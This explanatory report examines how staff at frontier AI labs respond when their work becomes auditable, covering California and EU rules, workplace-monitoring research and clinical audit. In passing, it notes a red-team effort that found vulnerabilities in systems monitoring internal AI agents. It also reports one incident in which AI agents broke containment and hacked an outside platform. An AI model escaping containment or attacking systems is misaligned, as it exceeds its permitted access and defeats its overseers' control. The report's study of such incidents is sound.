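# How AI lab staff respond when their own conduct becomes auditable

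## What is recorded about staff at AI labs, and how can people respond?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Their staff do nearly all their work on computers, which keep audit logs, automatic records of who did what in a system and when. Conduct is auditable when it leaves a record that someone other than the actor can later check. Much of the work at these companies is now auditable, partly because the models are worth stealing and partly because governments have begun to ask what developers do with them in-house. How staff will react is more a question about people at work than about AI, and most of what is known about it comes from other workplaces.

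### One working day

A hypothetical researcher at an AI lab badges into the building at nine, reads the overnight messages on Slack, a workplace chat application, and answers some email. She copies part of the company's code from a repository, where the code is stored and shared, to her laptop. She spends most of the morning working with an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent runs on a model the company has not released. After lunch she asks a colleague to approve a change to a training run, gets the approval and starts the run. At four she opens a document about another team's results, out of curiosity. By six her day could have left a door record, a few dozen messages, a list of files she opened and copied, the full text of everything she typed to the model, and an approval with her name and her colleague's on it.

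Of the staff records that AI companies keep and look at, chat and email at OpenAI are the best documented. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, cites former employees who said that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by the news outlet The Information that the company also searches these messages to find leakers. When a news article about internal operations appears, the security team gives its text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email. The system identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information's report rests on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Because the system lists everyone who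 had access, a researcher with permission to open a file would be on the list even if she never opened it.

There is less evidence about prompts to internal models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, mention that David Rein of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that Anthropic monitors agents at work inside the company, but not that anyone there reads what researchers write to the agents or files it under the researchers' names.

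The rest of her Tuesday is possible but not documented. Any large software company can log repository access, door badges and the approval of training runs, and AI labs probably log at least some of this. But that is an inference from ordinary office practice, and it does not establish how long the labs keep the records or who may search them.

### Three purposes, one log

Employers keep such records for at least three reasons. One is security against insider threats, people with authorised access who cause harm with it, deliberately or not. Another is to measure how much or how well people work, which researchers call electronic performance monitoring. A third is accountability, which means letting others check whether people kept the rules. The checker may be internal audit, a unit that examines the company's controls and reports to the board independently of the managers it examines, or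 an outside evaluator such as METR.

One log can serve all of these purposes, though they are easy to separate in principle. In the log of the researcher's morning with the agent, a security officer would look for signs that she was trying to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Her manager could count the tasks she finished, and an auditor would check whether company policy allowed her to use that model for that job. All three would use the same entries, and nothing in them determines who will read them next year.

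Records are sometimes read by people other than their original audience. People at OpenAI wrote their Slack messages for colleagues, and the security team now reportedly searches them. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials", written for some other purpose, for METR's work on an Anthropic report about sabotage risk. The first case served security and the second accountability, but in both, the writers may not have had the eventual reader in mind.

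Auditing staff is more complicated at AI labs than at hospitals or banks because labs keep some logs to monitor their models. Charnock and colleagues list logging interactions among the safety measures for models in internal use, alongside output monitoring and human review. The European Union's code for AI developers counts theft or sabotage "carried out by models" as a form of insider threat. But every log of a model's conduct also contains a person's instructions, so a researcher might welcome the log as protection against a misbehaving model and learn only later that it records her conduct too.

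How a staff member responds will depend on what she thinks the log is for. A company can promise to use the log only for security, but keeping that promise depends on whoever holds the log in the future. The law gives her limited protection. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated decision systems for discipline or dismissal. That restriction does not cover a manager who reads the same log and makes the decision personally.

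### What people can do about a record

Seven responses cover most of what staff might do, and they can occur together in one person.

- Compliance: people keep the rule. The researcher stops opening other teams' documents.
- Open objection: people challenge the recording to someone who can change it. She asks the head of security who reads her prompts and when the company deletes them.
- Gaming: people improve the recorded measure without improving the thing it stands for. She and a colleague approve each other's changes unread, because the company counts approvals.
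- Displacement: people move conduct from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. She takes a conversation about a doubtful test result off Slack and on to her own phone.
- Silence: people hold back. She has a worry about a training run and tells nobody.
- Resignation: people leave. She takes an offer from a company with looser rules.
- Active support: people help the recording to work. She asks for fuller approval records on her own team, so that a later reviewer can see who decided what.

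A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from legitimate speech or action because they fear how someone will use a record of it. The most obvious form is silence, but a researcher may also drop a legitimate experiment. The observation effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, is any change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is watching. The change can be for the better and need not involve fear.

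Several of these responses look similar to anyone who has only the log. Suppose Slack messages raising safety concerns fall by half after a company announces that it will search the archive. Staff may have fewer concerns, or they may be raising them by phone or keeping them to themselves. The archive would look the same in all three cases, and a manager who wanted good news could easily conclude that staff had fewer concerns. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the record, such as anonymous surveys, exit interviews, or a count of problems discovered in other ways. A study that reports only the recorded measure therefore deserves less weight than one that also checks it against such evidence.

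### What the rules require

Governments have asked AI developers for statements about risk and security that a company would find hard to back up without records of what its staff do, but they have not told developers to log what each employee asks a model.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the leading American example. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million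 in revenue in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", and how it manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Catastrophic here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

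The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their own frameworks. This puts implicit pressure on them to keep staff records, because a company that has publicly promised to restrict access to its weights will want to be able to show that it did.

Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee stole a model and no such harm or wider catastrophe followed, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft to the state. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, describes a different kind of case, in which OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reports that the state said the incident did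 not meet the threshold.

The law is in force, but some of its details are still being worked out. The state's official page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal for both incident reports and the summaries on internal use. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) treat basic matters, such as how detailed the frameworks should be, as choices that California still has to make well. They describe the approach as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted oversight laws. According to WilmerHale, two further California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised framework for AI audits.

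The European rules reach further into the working day. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission notes that the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The text of that chapter, in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), commits signatories to a list of security measures, several of which bear directly on staff:

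- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased model parameters (another word for weights) or the systems that manage that access;
- explicit authorisation of each person with access to the parameters, with a fresh check at least every six months;
- alerts when someone copies parameters to a device the company does not manage;
- "periodic personnel integrity testing";
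- software that detects suspicious activity on all networks and devices, with a security team to follow up the alerts.

A signatory may substitute other measures that meet the same objectives, and need not apply any to a model weaker than one anyone can already download. For the hypothetical researcher, though, the listed measures would probably mean monitoring software on her laptop and her name on an access list that someone reviews twice a year.

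The code is less demanding about reporting. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office about the model's past and expected uses, and whether it has helped to build, oversee or test other models. The developer may have used the model internally for months before that report is due. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose, and they propose a list that includes staff-use policies and tiers of access.

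Researchers differ somewhat on what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Charnock and colleagues drop the word "exclusively", since a model that is also on sale can do safety-critical work inside the company. The broader definition suits the study of staff better, because a researcher's prompts can be logged whether or not the public can use the same model. Internal model use therefore means here any use of AI models by a developer's own staff, including unreleased models.

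The code is now backed by enforcement powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed it, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, require access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report violations.

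### Why the evidence comes from other workplaces

Almost no controlled research exists on how staff at AI developers respond when their own conduct becomes auditable. The companies are few and secretive, and an outsider cannot turn on logging for only half the teams. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap even about how these companies deploy AI internally.

The direct evidence is thin, as one footnote shows. Charnock and colleagues suggest that disclosure can make developers stick more closely to responsible practices, citing a 2005 work by Vinten and colleagues which found that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect an audit. That may well hold for AI researchers too. But Charnock and colleagues apply a finding about employees to companies, and "improve their performance" could mean honest compliance, gaming, or a brief cleanup just before the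 audit.

Most of the argument therefore has to rely on analogies with doctors, pilots, lorry drivers, bank traders and police officers. It is too easy to pick whichever profession suits the conclusion. Stix and colleagues offer a better model. Looking for lessons on internal deployment, they reviewed seven fields, including reactor research, experimental aircraft and new drugs. They then concentrated on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these were most like AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm could spread. Those criteria suit a study of hazards, but comparing how staff behave requires criteria that describe the staff and their position.

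The first factor is professional autonomy, or how far people decide for themselves what good work is. A researcher who chooses her own experiments is closer to a hospital consultant than to a call-centre worker with a script, and she is more likely to take a record as a challenge to her judgement. Outside job offers also matter because they make it easier to resign or object openly. Workers who cannot easily leave have to express their unhappiness in other ways, so a study of them may find few resignations and a lot of gaming. Those proportions are not a reliable guide to a laboratory whose rivals are hiring.

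Most comparisons with other occupations fall short on technical skill. A lorry driver did not build the device in the cab, but staff at an AI developer may have written the logging system, or may work near the person who did, and can know exactly which channels it misses. Evidence from less technical occupations probably understates how well they could move their conduct to unlogged channels if they wanted to.

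Whether AI lab staff would want to resist a recording system depends partly on their belief in the mission. People who joined a company because they think AI is dangerous have a reason to support records that could expose a reckless decision. But they also have a reason to resist or work around a system if they suspect it exists to find out who talked to a journalist. Belief in the mission plays a similar role in medicine and policing, but mostly not in warehouse work.

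Who holds the record also matters. It may be a colleague in the same trade, a line manager, the security department, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and each has different powers over the person recorded. How surgeons respond when their results go only to other surgeons is therefore a poor guide to how researchers respond when their messages go to the people who investigate leaks, even if the two groups have similar training, pay and pride in their work.

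## Does monitoring improve work, and what does it cost?

Researchers have studied electronic performance monitoring since the 1980s, mostly in people who have little in common with AI researchers, such as call-centre agents, restaurant servers, gas mechanics and students doing short tasks for pay. Psychologists have mainly asked whether people work better when monitored and how they feel about it. On average, they find no gain in performance and a little more stress. Economists have focused more on cheating and theft, and some have found large benefits. What each employer was monitoring helps explain the different results.

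### The average effects

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines results from 70 independent samples into weighted averages. Each result is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The rule-breaking category, which psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues.

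| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These are small numbers. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people (0.11 squared). If stress follows a bell curve and equal numbers of workers are monitored and unmonitored, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

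The true effects also vary considerably between studies. For performance, Siegel and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.10. If the effects follow a bell curve, most lie between about −0.2 and 0.2, so monitoring probably goes with better work in some places and worse work in others. The standard deviation for rule-breaking is larger (0.16), so monitoring may well go with less rule-breaking in some workplaces.

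The rule-breaking figure is the least reliable of the four. It rests on only 11 samples, and the studies measured rule-breaking by asking employees or their co-workers. Nearly all of the studies took place outside the laboratory, where employers with discipline problems have more reason to install monitoring. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because rule-breaking led employers to monitor.

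The other large meta-analysis of 2022, led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covered more than 23,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, it found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and more stress under every type of monitoring. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), used 73 samples with 17,512 people. It reported a small correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance of assigned tasks, 0.19 with stress and −0.02 with satisfaction.

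Kalischko and Riedl's *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (2021) found much the same picture using a cruder method, counting studies. On performance, nine reported a benefit, four reported harm and seven found no effect. On employees' commitment to the employer, one result was favourable, nine were unfavourable and four were neutral. Counting gives small and large studies equal weight, so the meta-analyses are a better guide to the size of the effects. But their averages conceal the finding, in seven studies, that difficult tasks made the effect on performance worse. That is a reason to doubt that gains from call centres would carry over to research. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye* (2014), for instance, found that call quality was better where assessments were closer together, but handling calls, unlike choosing the next experiment, is well-practised work with an agreed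 standard.

### Purpose, intrusiveness and openness

Ravid's group also examined which features of monitoring matter. In the 2020 version, more intrusive monitoring, meaning that it covered more of what people did, singled out individuals or left them less control, correlated with worse attitudes to work (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22, though from only six samples). Employees with more control over how and when they were monitored had better attitudes (0.24). Openness about the monitoring had a similar correlation with attitudes and a larger one with satisfaction (0.38), but its correlation with performance (0.10) could not be distinguished from zero. Employers who explain their monitoring can therefore expect staff to resent it less, but nobody has shown that staff will also work better.

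The evidence that the stated purpose of monitoring matters is weaker. Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with task performance of about 0.20 when the stated purpose was safety or administration, a category that includes keeping records for legal reasons. The correlation was 0.08 when the purpose was to appraise performance or prevent losses, and −0.05 when employers gave no reason. This order is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues, who also compared purposes, found differences too small and uncertain to interpret. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that a lab should describe its logs as a safety measure, and doing so would help only if staff believed it.

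How employers use the data seems to matter more for well-being. When the monitoring system gave workers feedback, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. The correlation with satisfaction was also more negative when workers had performance targets (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without). AI developers usually store audit logs and don't use them to set targets. On this evidence, the logs should be easier to live with than a dashboard that ranks people by output, though a developer could later use them to build one.

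Who can see the data also matters. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises research in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to judge descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers had access to the data, participants saw a greater invasion of privacy, felt more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept the system. They were reacting to imagined workplaces, but the result fits the common suspicion that managers will eventually use such records to appraise staff.

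### The case for deterrence

Economists start from the person who is thinking of breaking a rule. Let g be what she would gain, F what it would cost her if her employer caught her, and p the probability of being caught. If she cares only about the expected gain, she keeps the rule when

p × F > g.

Suppose an employee could make $500 from a false expense claim, and losing her job would cost her $20,000. If the chance of detection is 1%, the expected penalty is $200 and she files the claim. At 5% it is $1,000 and she does not. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, and it implies that an employer can deter misconduct by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty. Monitoring raises the chance of detection, but it deters people only if they believe they are more likely to be caught. A system that staff have never heard of therefore deters nobody,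 and one that they know nobody checks deters very little.

The best evidence that monitoring can work in this way comes from restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants from five American chains that installed software called Restaurant Guard. Servers could steal in various ways, such as by canceling a sale in the computer after the customer had paid cash and keeping the money. The software searched the transaction records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the server. It flagged only cases so blatant that the server could hardly defend them.

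The restaurants installed the software at different times, in an order set by the travel schedule of the vendor's installation team. As far as the researchers could tell, that schedule had nothing to do with how much theft a restaurant had, so they could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting for it. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment but much stronger than asking monitored and unmonitored workers how they behave.

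Flagged theft was modest to begin with and fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because servers learned only gradually what the software could detect. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and sales of drinks, the main target of theft, rose by about 10.5%.

The gain in revenue is more than a hundred times the fall in flagged theft. The software may have stopped a lot of theft that it never flagged, or servers may have worked harder at honest sales to make up for lost income. Probably both happened, and Pierce and colleagues found some evidence that servers worked harder. Tips on card payments, which depend on the customer's opinion of the service, rose by about 0.3 percentage points from a base of 14.8%, and servers who had been there before the software arrived sold about $2 more an hour.

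Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave after restaurants installed the software, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report about them, so the researchers inferred that most had chosen to go. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) confirms that most of the improvement came from changed behaviour and little from turnover. Managers had to fire very few people because the threat of dismissal was credible and servers could earn more honestly in the same shift.

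Restaurant servers could earn more in tips by redirecting the effort they had been spending on theft, but a researcher who stops opening other teams' files gets no similar reward.

### Control as a sign of distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control*, a 2006 paper by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes a laboratory experiment that challenged an assumption related to the deterrence account of monitoring. On that account, monitoring can waste money but cannot make conduct worse. In the experiment, one player, the worker, held 120 points and decided how many to give up. Another player, the boss, received two points for each point the worker gave up. Before the worker chose, the boss could either impose a low minimum or leave the decision entirely free.

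If a worker is purely selfish, imposing a minimum can only help the boss, because the worker can no longer give nothing. But many workers were not purely selfish, and they gave less to a boss who imposed a minimum than to one who didn't. With the lower minimums, this loss was larger than what the boss gained from the selfish workers. Many workers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Most bosses seem to have expected something like this, since they chose not to impose one.

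The finding is famous but somewhat fragile. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment several times and reported in 2012 that control still had hidden costs, but that these were mostly not large enough to cancel its direct benefit. The experiment also differs from an audit log, because the boss in the game restricts what the worker can do, while a log records what she does without restricting it.

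Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested monitoring more directly. They hired people for online piecework and designed the task so that they could observe misconduct. Workers misbehaved less when they received a statement of the organisation's values, which was either about its social and environmental responsibility or an ethics code for staff. When the researchers also told workers that they were being monitored, most of that improvement disappeared, and there were signs that this was because workers felt less trusted. This should concern AI developers that rely on a sense of mission, though the experiment is a weak test of what a shared mission can withstand, because the workers had only read one statement from a temporary employer.

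Chase Thiel and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in *Stripped of Agency*, first published online in 2021. They argued that people under monitoring feel less responsible for their own conduct because they see noticing problems as the job of whoever is checking. They tested the idea with a survey of employees and an experiment in which people could cheat. The monitored participants broke more rules, and a weaker sense of responsibility helped to explain why. The effect was smaller among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

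This could happen at an AI lab without any resentment. A researcher starts a questionable training run, assumes the security team would object to the recorded run if it saw a problem, and thinks no more about it, though nobody in security has looked. Still, Thiel's result should not count as extra confirmation of the meta-analysis's link between monitoring and rule-breaking, because Siegel and colleagues had already included that work among their 11 samples.

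Some field evidence suggests the opposite. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with remote workers in Kenya who were directly paid for only some parts of their job. The researchers made the activity of the people checking the work more visible, without changing the pay or the monitoring technology. Performance improved on the parts that weren't directly paid, where distrust should have reduced voluntary effort. Perhaps isolated workers took the checking as a sign that somebody cared about the result. Deng, Lu and colleagues, in *The power of precision*, likewise found that employees under algorithmic monitoring were more inclined to see their organisation as fair, possibly because they preferred an impartial record to the judgement of a biased boss.

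### Useful work that looks wrong

Ethan Bernstein's factory study, *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), raises a different problem, which is that workers hid good work when they were watched. Bernstein studied a mobile-phone factory in southern China, where managers could easily see the open production lines. Research assistants who took jobs on the lines found that workers had developed faster methods but went back to the official one when a manager came into view, because explaining an unapproved improvement was more trouble than it was worth.

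Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines, and their output rose and stayed higher. The workers could now experiment, swap tasks and fix small problems without outsiders watching. The curtains hid only how they worked, so they still had some accountability: they could see one another, and the factory still counted what each line produced.

In *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (2026), Bernstein and Shelley Xin Li studied service mechanics at an American gas utility. The mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already recorded how they spent their time, but only supervisors could see the figures. Mechanics in four work centres gained direct access to their own and their teammates' figures, while those in seven others did not. The utility monitored both groups throughout, so the experiment tested the effect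 of giving workers access to the records, not the effect of monitoring itself.

Time labelled "nonproductive" fell by 11% compared with the other centres. Productive time, which brought in revenue, did not clearly rise. Most of the saved time went to whatever other activity was most convenient. The mechanics talked more about not wanting to stand out for the wrong reasons than about doing more productive work, and one said the data led people to "conform, not excel".

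The effect was larger among mechanics who thought their supervisors unsupportive and among those with little interest in the work itself. Many people at AI developers care a lot about the work, so if the same pattern holds there, access to a record of how they spend their time should change their behaviour less than it changed the mechanics'. This finding doesn't show how they would react to a record of what they are allowed to access.

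### How all of this can be true

It helps to add one term to the deterrence condition. Pierce and colleagues included it in their own model: people may also bear a moral cost when they do something wrong, even if nobody finds out. Call it m. The person now keeps the rule when

p × F + m > g.

Take the false expense claim again, with a gain of $500 and a penalty of $20,000, and suppose the employee would give up $400 to keep a clear conscience. With a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $200. Together these come to $600, which is more than the gain, so she stays honest. Now suppose her employer introduces half-hearted monitoring that raises the chance to 2%. If she finds this insulting, or concludes that honesty is now someone else's responsibility, the value she puts on a clear conscience might fall to $50. Adding the expected penalty of $400 gives only $450, so she files the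 claim even though detection is twice as likely. If the employer had raised the chance to 5%, the expected penalty would have been $1,000, enough to deter her regardless of her conscience.

The figures are invented, and no study has measured m in dollars, but the arithmetic shows how monitoring could cut theft by restaurant servers and also cancel the effect of an ethics code on online workers. Restaurant Guard identified a specific server and an act she could hardly explain away, so p rose sharply for theft. A vague announcement of monitoring may change p very little while still conveying distrust. The worst choice for an employer would then be a conspicuous system that staff know is ineffective, and engineers are well placed to judge whether a system works.

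In the factory, being watched by managers deterred workers from departing from the official method, even though many of those departures were improvements. Watching tends to suppress whatever people expect to be blamed for. The employer gains when that is stealing cash, but can lose when it is trying something that might not work or leaving a mess halfway through a repair. The gas mechanics fall somewhere between, since they did less of what the company had labelled bad but not noticeably more of what it had labelled good. The average effect across many jobs that mix these cases could easily be near zero.

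Staff at an AI developer engage in both kinds of conduct. Copying a model's weights to a private device is like voiding a cash sale, in that it is easy to define and there is almost never a good reason to do it. A researcher's prompts to an internal model are more like the work behind the curtain. They include bad ideas, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and questions she would be embarrassed for a senior colleague to read. The restaurant study supports a narrow alarm for copying weights, but it doesn't support letting managers browse prompts.

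How managers explain monitoring can also matter. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, by Namrata Kala and Elizabeth Lyons, describes a randomised trial. According to UC San Diego, it involved 434 remote workers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, all under digital surveillance at the start. The researchers sorted the workers into high and low performers, then varied both the surveillance and the reason given for it.

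Scientific American reports that managers let some of the high performers switch off the monitoring without explaining why, and their productivity fell by nearly 20%. Managers told others that they had earned the same freedom through their impressive output, and their productivity did not fall. The effect of the permission depended on what the manager said about it, so the loss of monitoring alone does not explain the drop.

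The result for low performers is harder to interpret. heise online's *Working from home* reports that one group stayed under monitoring and was told to improve, but not that poor work was the reason. This group was 17% less productive than a group that was told its work was inadequate and could switch the software off. The groups differed in both monitoring and explanation, so the 17% gap cannot be attributed to surveillance alone. Lyons concluded that companies would probably do better to spend money on good management than on monitoring technology.

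### Engineers, researchers and rare events

Among recent studies, a survey in China covers the workers most similar to software engineers. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in internet finance in two rounds between April and June 2024. Some people in that industry develop software or work on cybersecurity, while others sell products or answer customers. Monitoring to help people develop and monitoring to prevent misconduct were both associated with better performance, although the researchers had expected the second to be associated with worse performance.

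The study by Zhang and colleagues is a useful example of technical staff reporting no harm from preventive monitoring, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. Employees rated their own performance on statements such as "My work efficiency is very high", and someone who likes her employer may rate both the monitoring and herself generously. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the ratings with anything the employees had produced. Because the sample mixed different jobs, we also can't tell how the engineers in particular responded.

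The older research has its own limits. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies are concentrated in call centres, where work is highly standardised. In one of the laboratory studies, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Laboratory tasks may be a particularly poor guide to stress, because a student who will leave in an hour has little to fear from the record. On average, laboratory studies showed no link between monitoring and stress, while field studies showed a correlation of 0.16. This difference may also arise because employers that monitor heavily run workplaces that are stressful in other ways.

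Another weakness of short studies is that the observation effect may wear off. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed several lines of research and judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. König told Scientific American that workers may briefly do better under monitoring but tend to return to their normal routines as they get used to it. In the restaurant study, however, the effect grew over three months, which suggests that it need not fade when managers receive a usable report every week. Nobody has followed AI researchers long enough to see which pattern they show.

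The largest gap in the evidence concerns the theft of a frontier model, which is the conduct AI developers most want to prevent. Loafing and small thefts are common enough to count, but model theft is not. Suppose that one employee in 5,000 would attempt it in a given year. The 11 samples on rule-breaking contain 2,815 people, so researchers who followed all of them for a year should expect to find only about 0.6 attempts. A correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and everyday misbehaviour is almost no evidence about whether monitoring would stop someone from stealing a model. A company therefore has to judge an alarm on its weights mainly by having its own people try to take them and checking whether the alarm goes off.

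## What happens when clinicians' practice is audited?

Unlike most research on workplace monitoring, research on clinical audit includes hundreds of randomised trials on highly trained people who are used to deciding for themselves what good work is. The conduct that hospitals audit, such as prescribing a drug or cleaning one's hands, also happens often enough to count, unlike the theft of an AI model. When colleagues or researchers measure doctors' practice and tell them the result, practice usually improves a little. When a government publishes the result or sacks managers over it, the recorded figures can improve far more, but only part of that improvement is real.

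### The audit and feedback cycle

Audit and feedback means measuring a clinician's practice against a standard and reporting the result back to that clinician. Suppose a group of family doctors wants to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics. The cycle would run like this:

1. The group agrees on a standard, such as no antibiotics for an ordinary cold.
2. Someone collects each doctor's prescriptions over six months and works out how often she met the standard.
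3. They compare her figure with a target or with other doctors' figures.
4. They give her the result on paper, on a screen or in conversation, perhaps with advice on what to change.
5. She changes her practice or carries on as before, and the next audit shows which.

A doctor might learn that she prescribed antibiotics for 30% of colds, while her best-performing colleagues did so for 8%. The method need not involve any other consequence for her. It relies on her wanting to treat patients well, or at least not wanting to lag behind her colleagues.

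### What 292 trials found

The main review of this method comes from Cochrane, an international network that compiles medical evidence. *Audit and feedback*, updated in March 2025 by Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, covers 292 randomised trials. Doctors received the feedback in about four-fifths of the trials, and the most common subjects were prescribing and test ordering. According to Cochrane's summary, the feedback came from the researchers, supervisors or colleagues, and some clinicians received a single report while others received one every month.

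Of the trials, 177 compared feedback with no feedback and measured how often clinicians did what the standard recommended. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, so if clinicians without feedback follow a guideline for 60 patients in 100, those with feedback would typically follow it for about 63. The middle half of the results lay between 0 and 8.6 points, and roughly a quarter showed no improvement.

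Ivers and colleagues also calculated an average that gave more weight to larger trials, which was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The average is probably higher than the median because a minority of trials found much bigger gains. Both figures may somewhat overstate the effect of feedback, since many of the clinicians also received training or reminders, and gains were larger where researchers added more of these. The previous edition, *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, 2012), included 140 trials, and *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* described the effects of feedback in much the same terms, as often small but potentially important.

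Feedback led to larger gains when it described individual clinicians rather than their teams, and when it compared them with top performers or a benchmark. It also helped if the feedback involved a local colleague they knew, if they could discuss it, and if it came with a plan for what to do next. Comparing clinicians with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, perhaps because about half will learn that they are already above average and relax. Clinicians who started from a low level improved more.

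These patterns come mostly from comparing one trial with another, and the trials differed in many ways. Trials that directly compared two designs support only two of the conclusions, that comparison with peers works better than no comparison and that feedback should help clinicians identify the most important problems. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. Clinicians may stop reading the reports after the first few, or researchers may have repeated the feedback where habits were hardest to change.

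The advantage of individual figures seems to conflict with Ravid and colleagues' finding that monitoring with intrusive features, including singling people out, was associated with worse attitudes and performance. The most likely explanation is that in audit and feedback, clinicians receive their own figures and can act on them. An AI developer could try the same approach with routine safety work by telling each researcher how often she completed the required risk check before a training run, alongside the figure for the people who do it most reliably. The medical trials suggest a gain of a few percentage points, which would be useful against forgetfulness but is far too small to rely on against an insider who means harm.

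### Hand hygiene and the visible auditor

Every clinician knows to clean their hands to prevent infections, and for decades hospitals have audited whether they do, usually by sending someone to the ward to watch. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* notes that experts still widely regard this method as the "gold standard", because a trained observer can judge whether each contact with a patient called for clean hands. An electronic counter on a dispenser records only that somebody pressed the lever, but staff can usually see a human observer.

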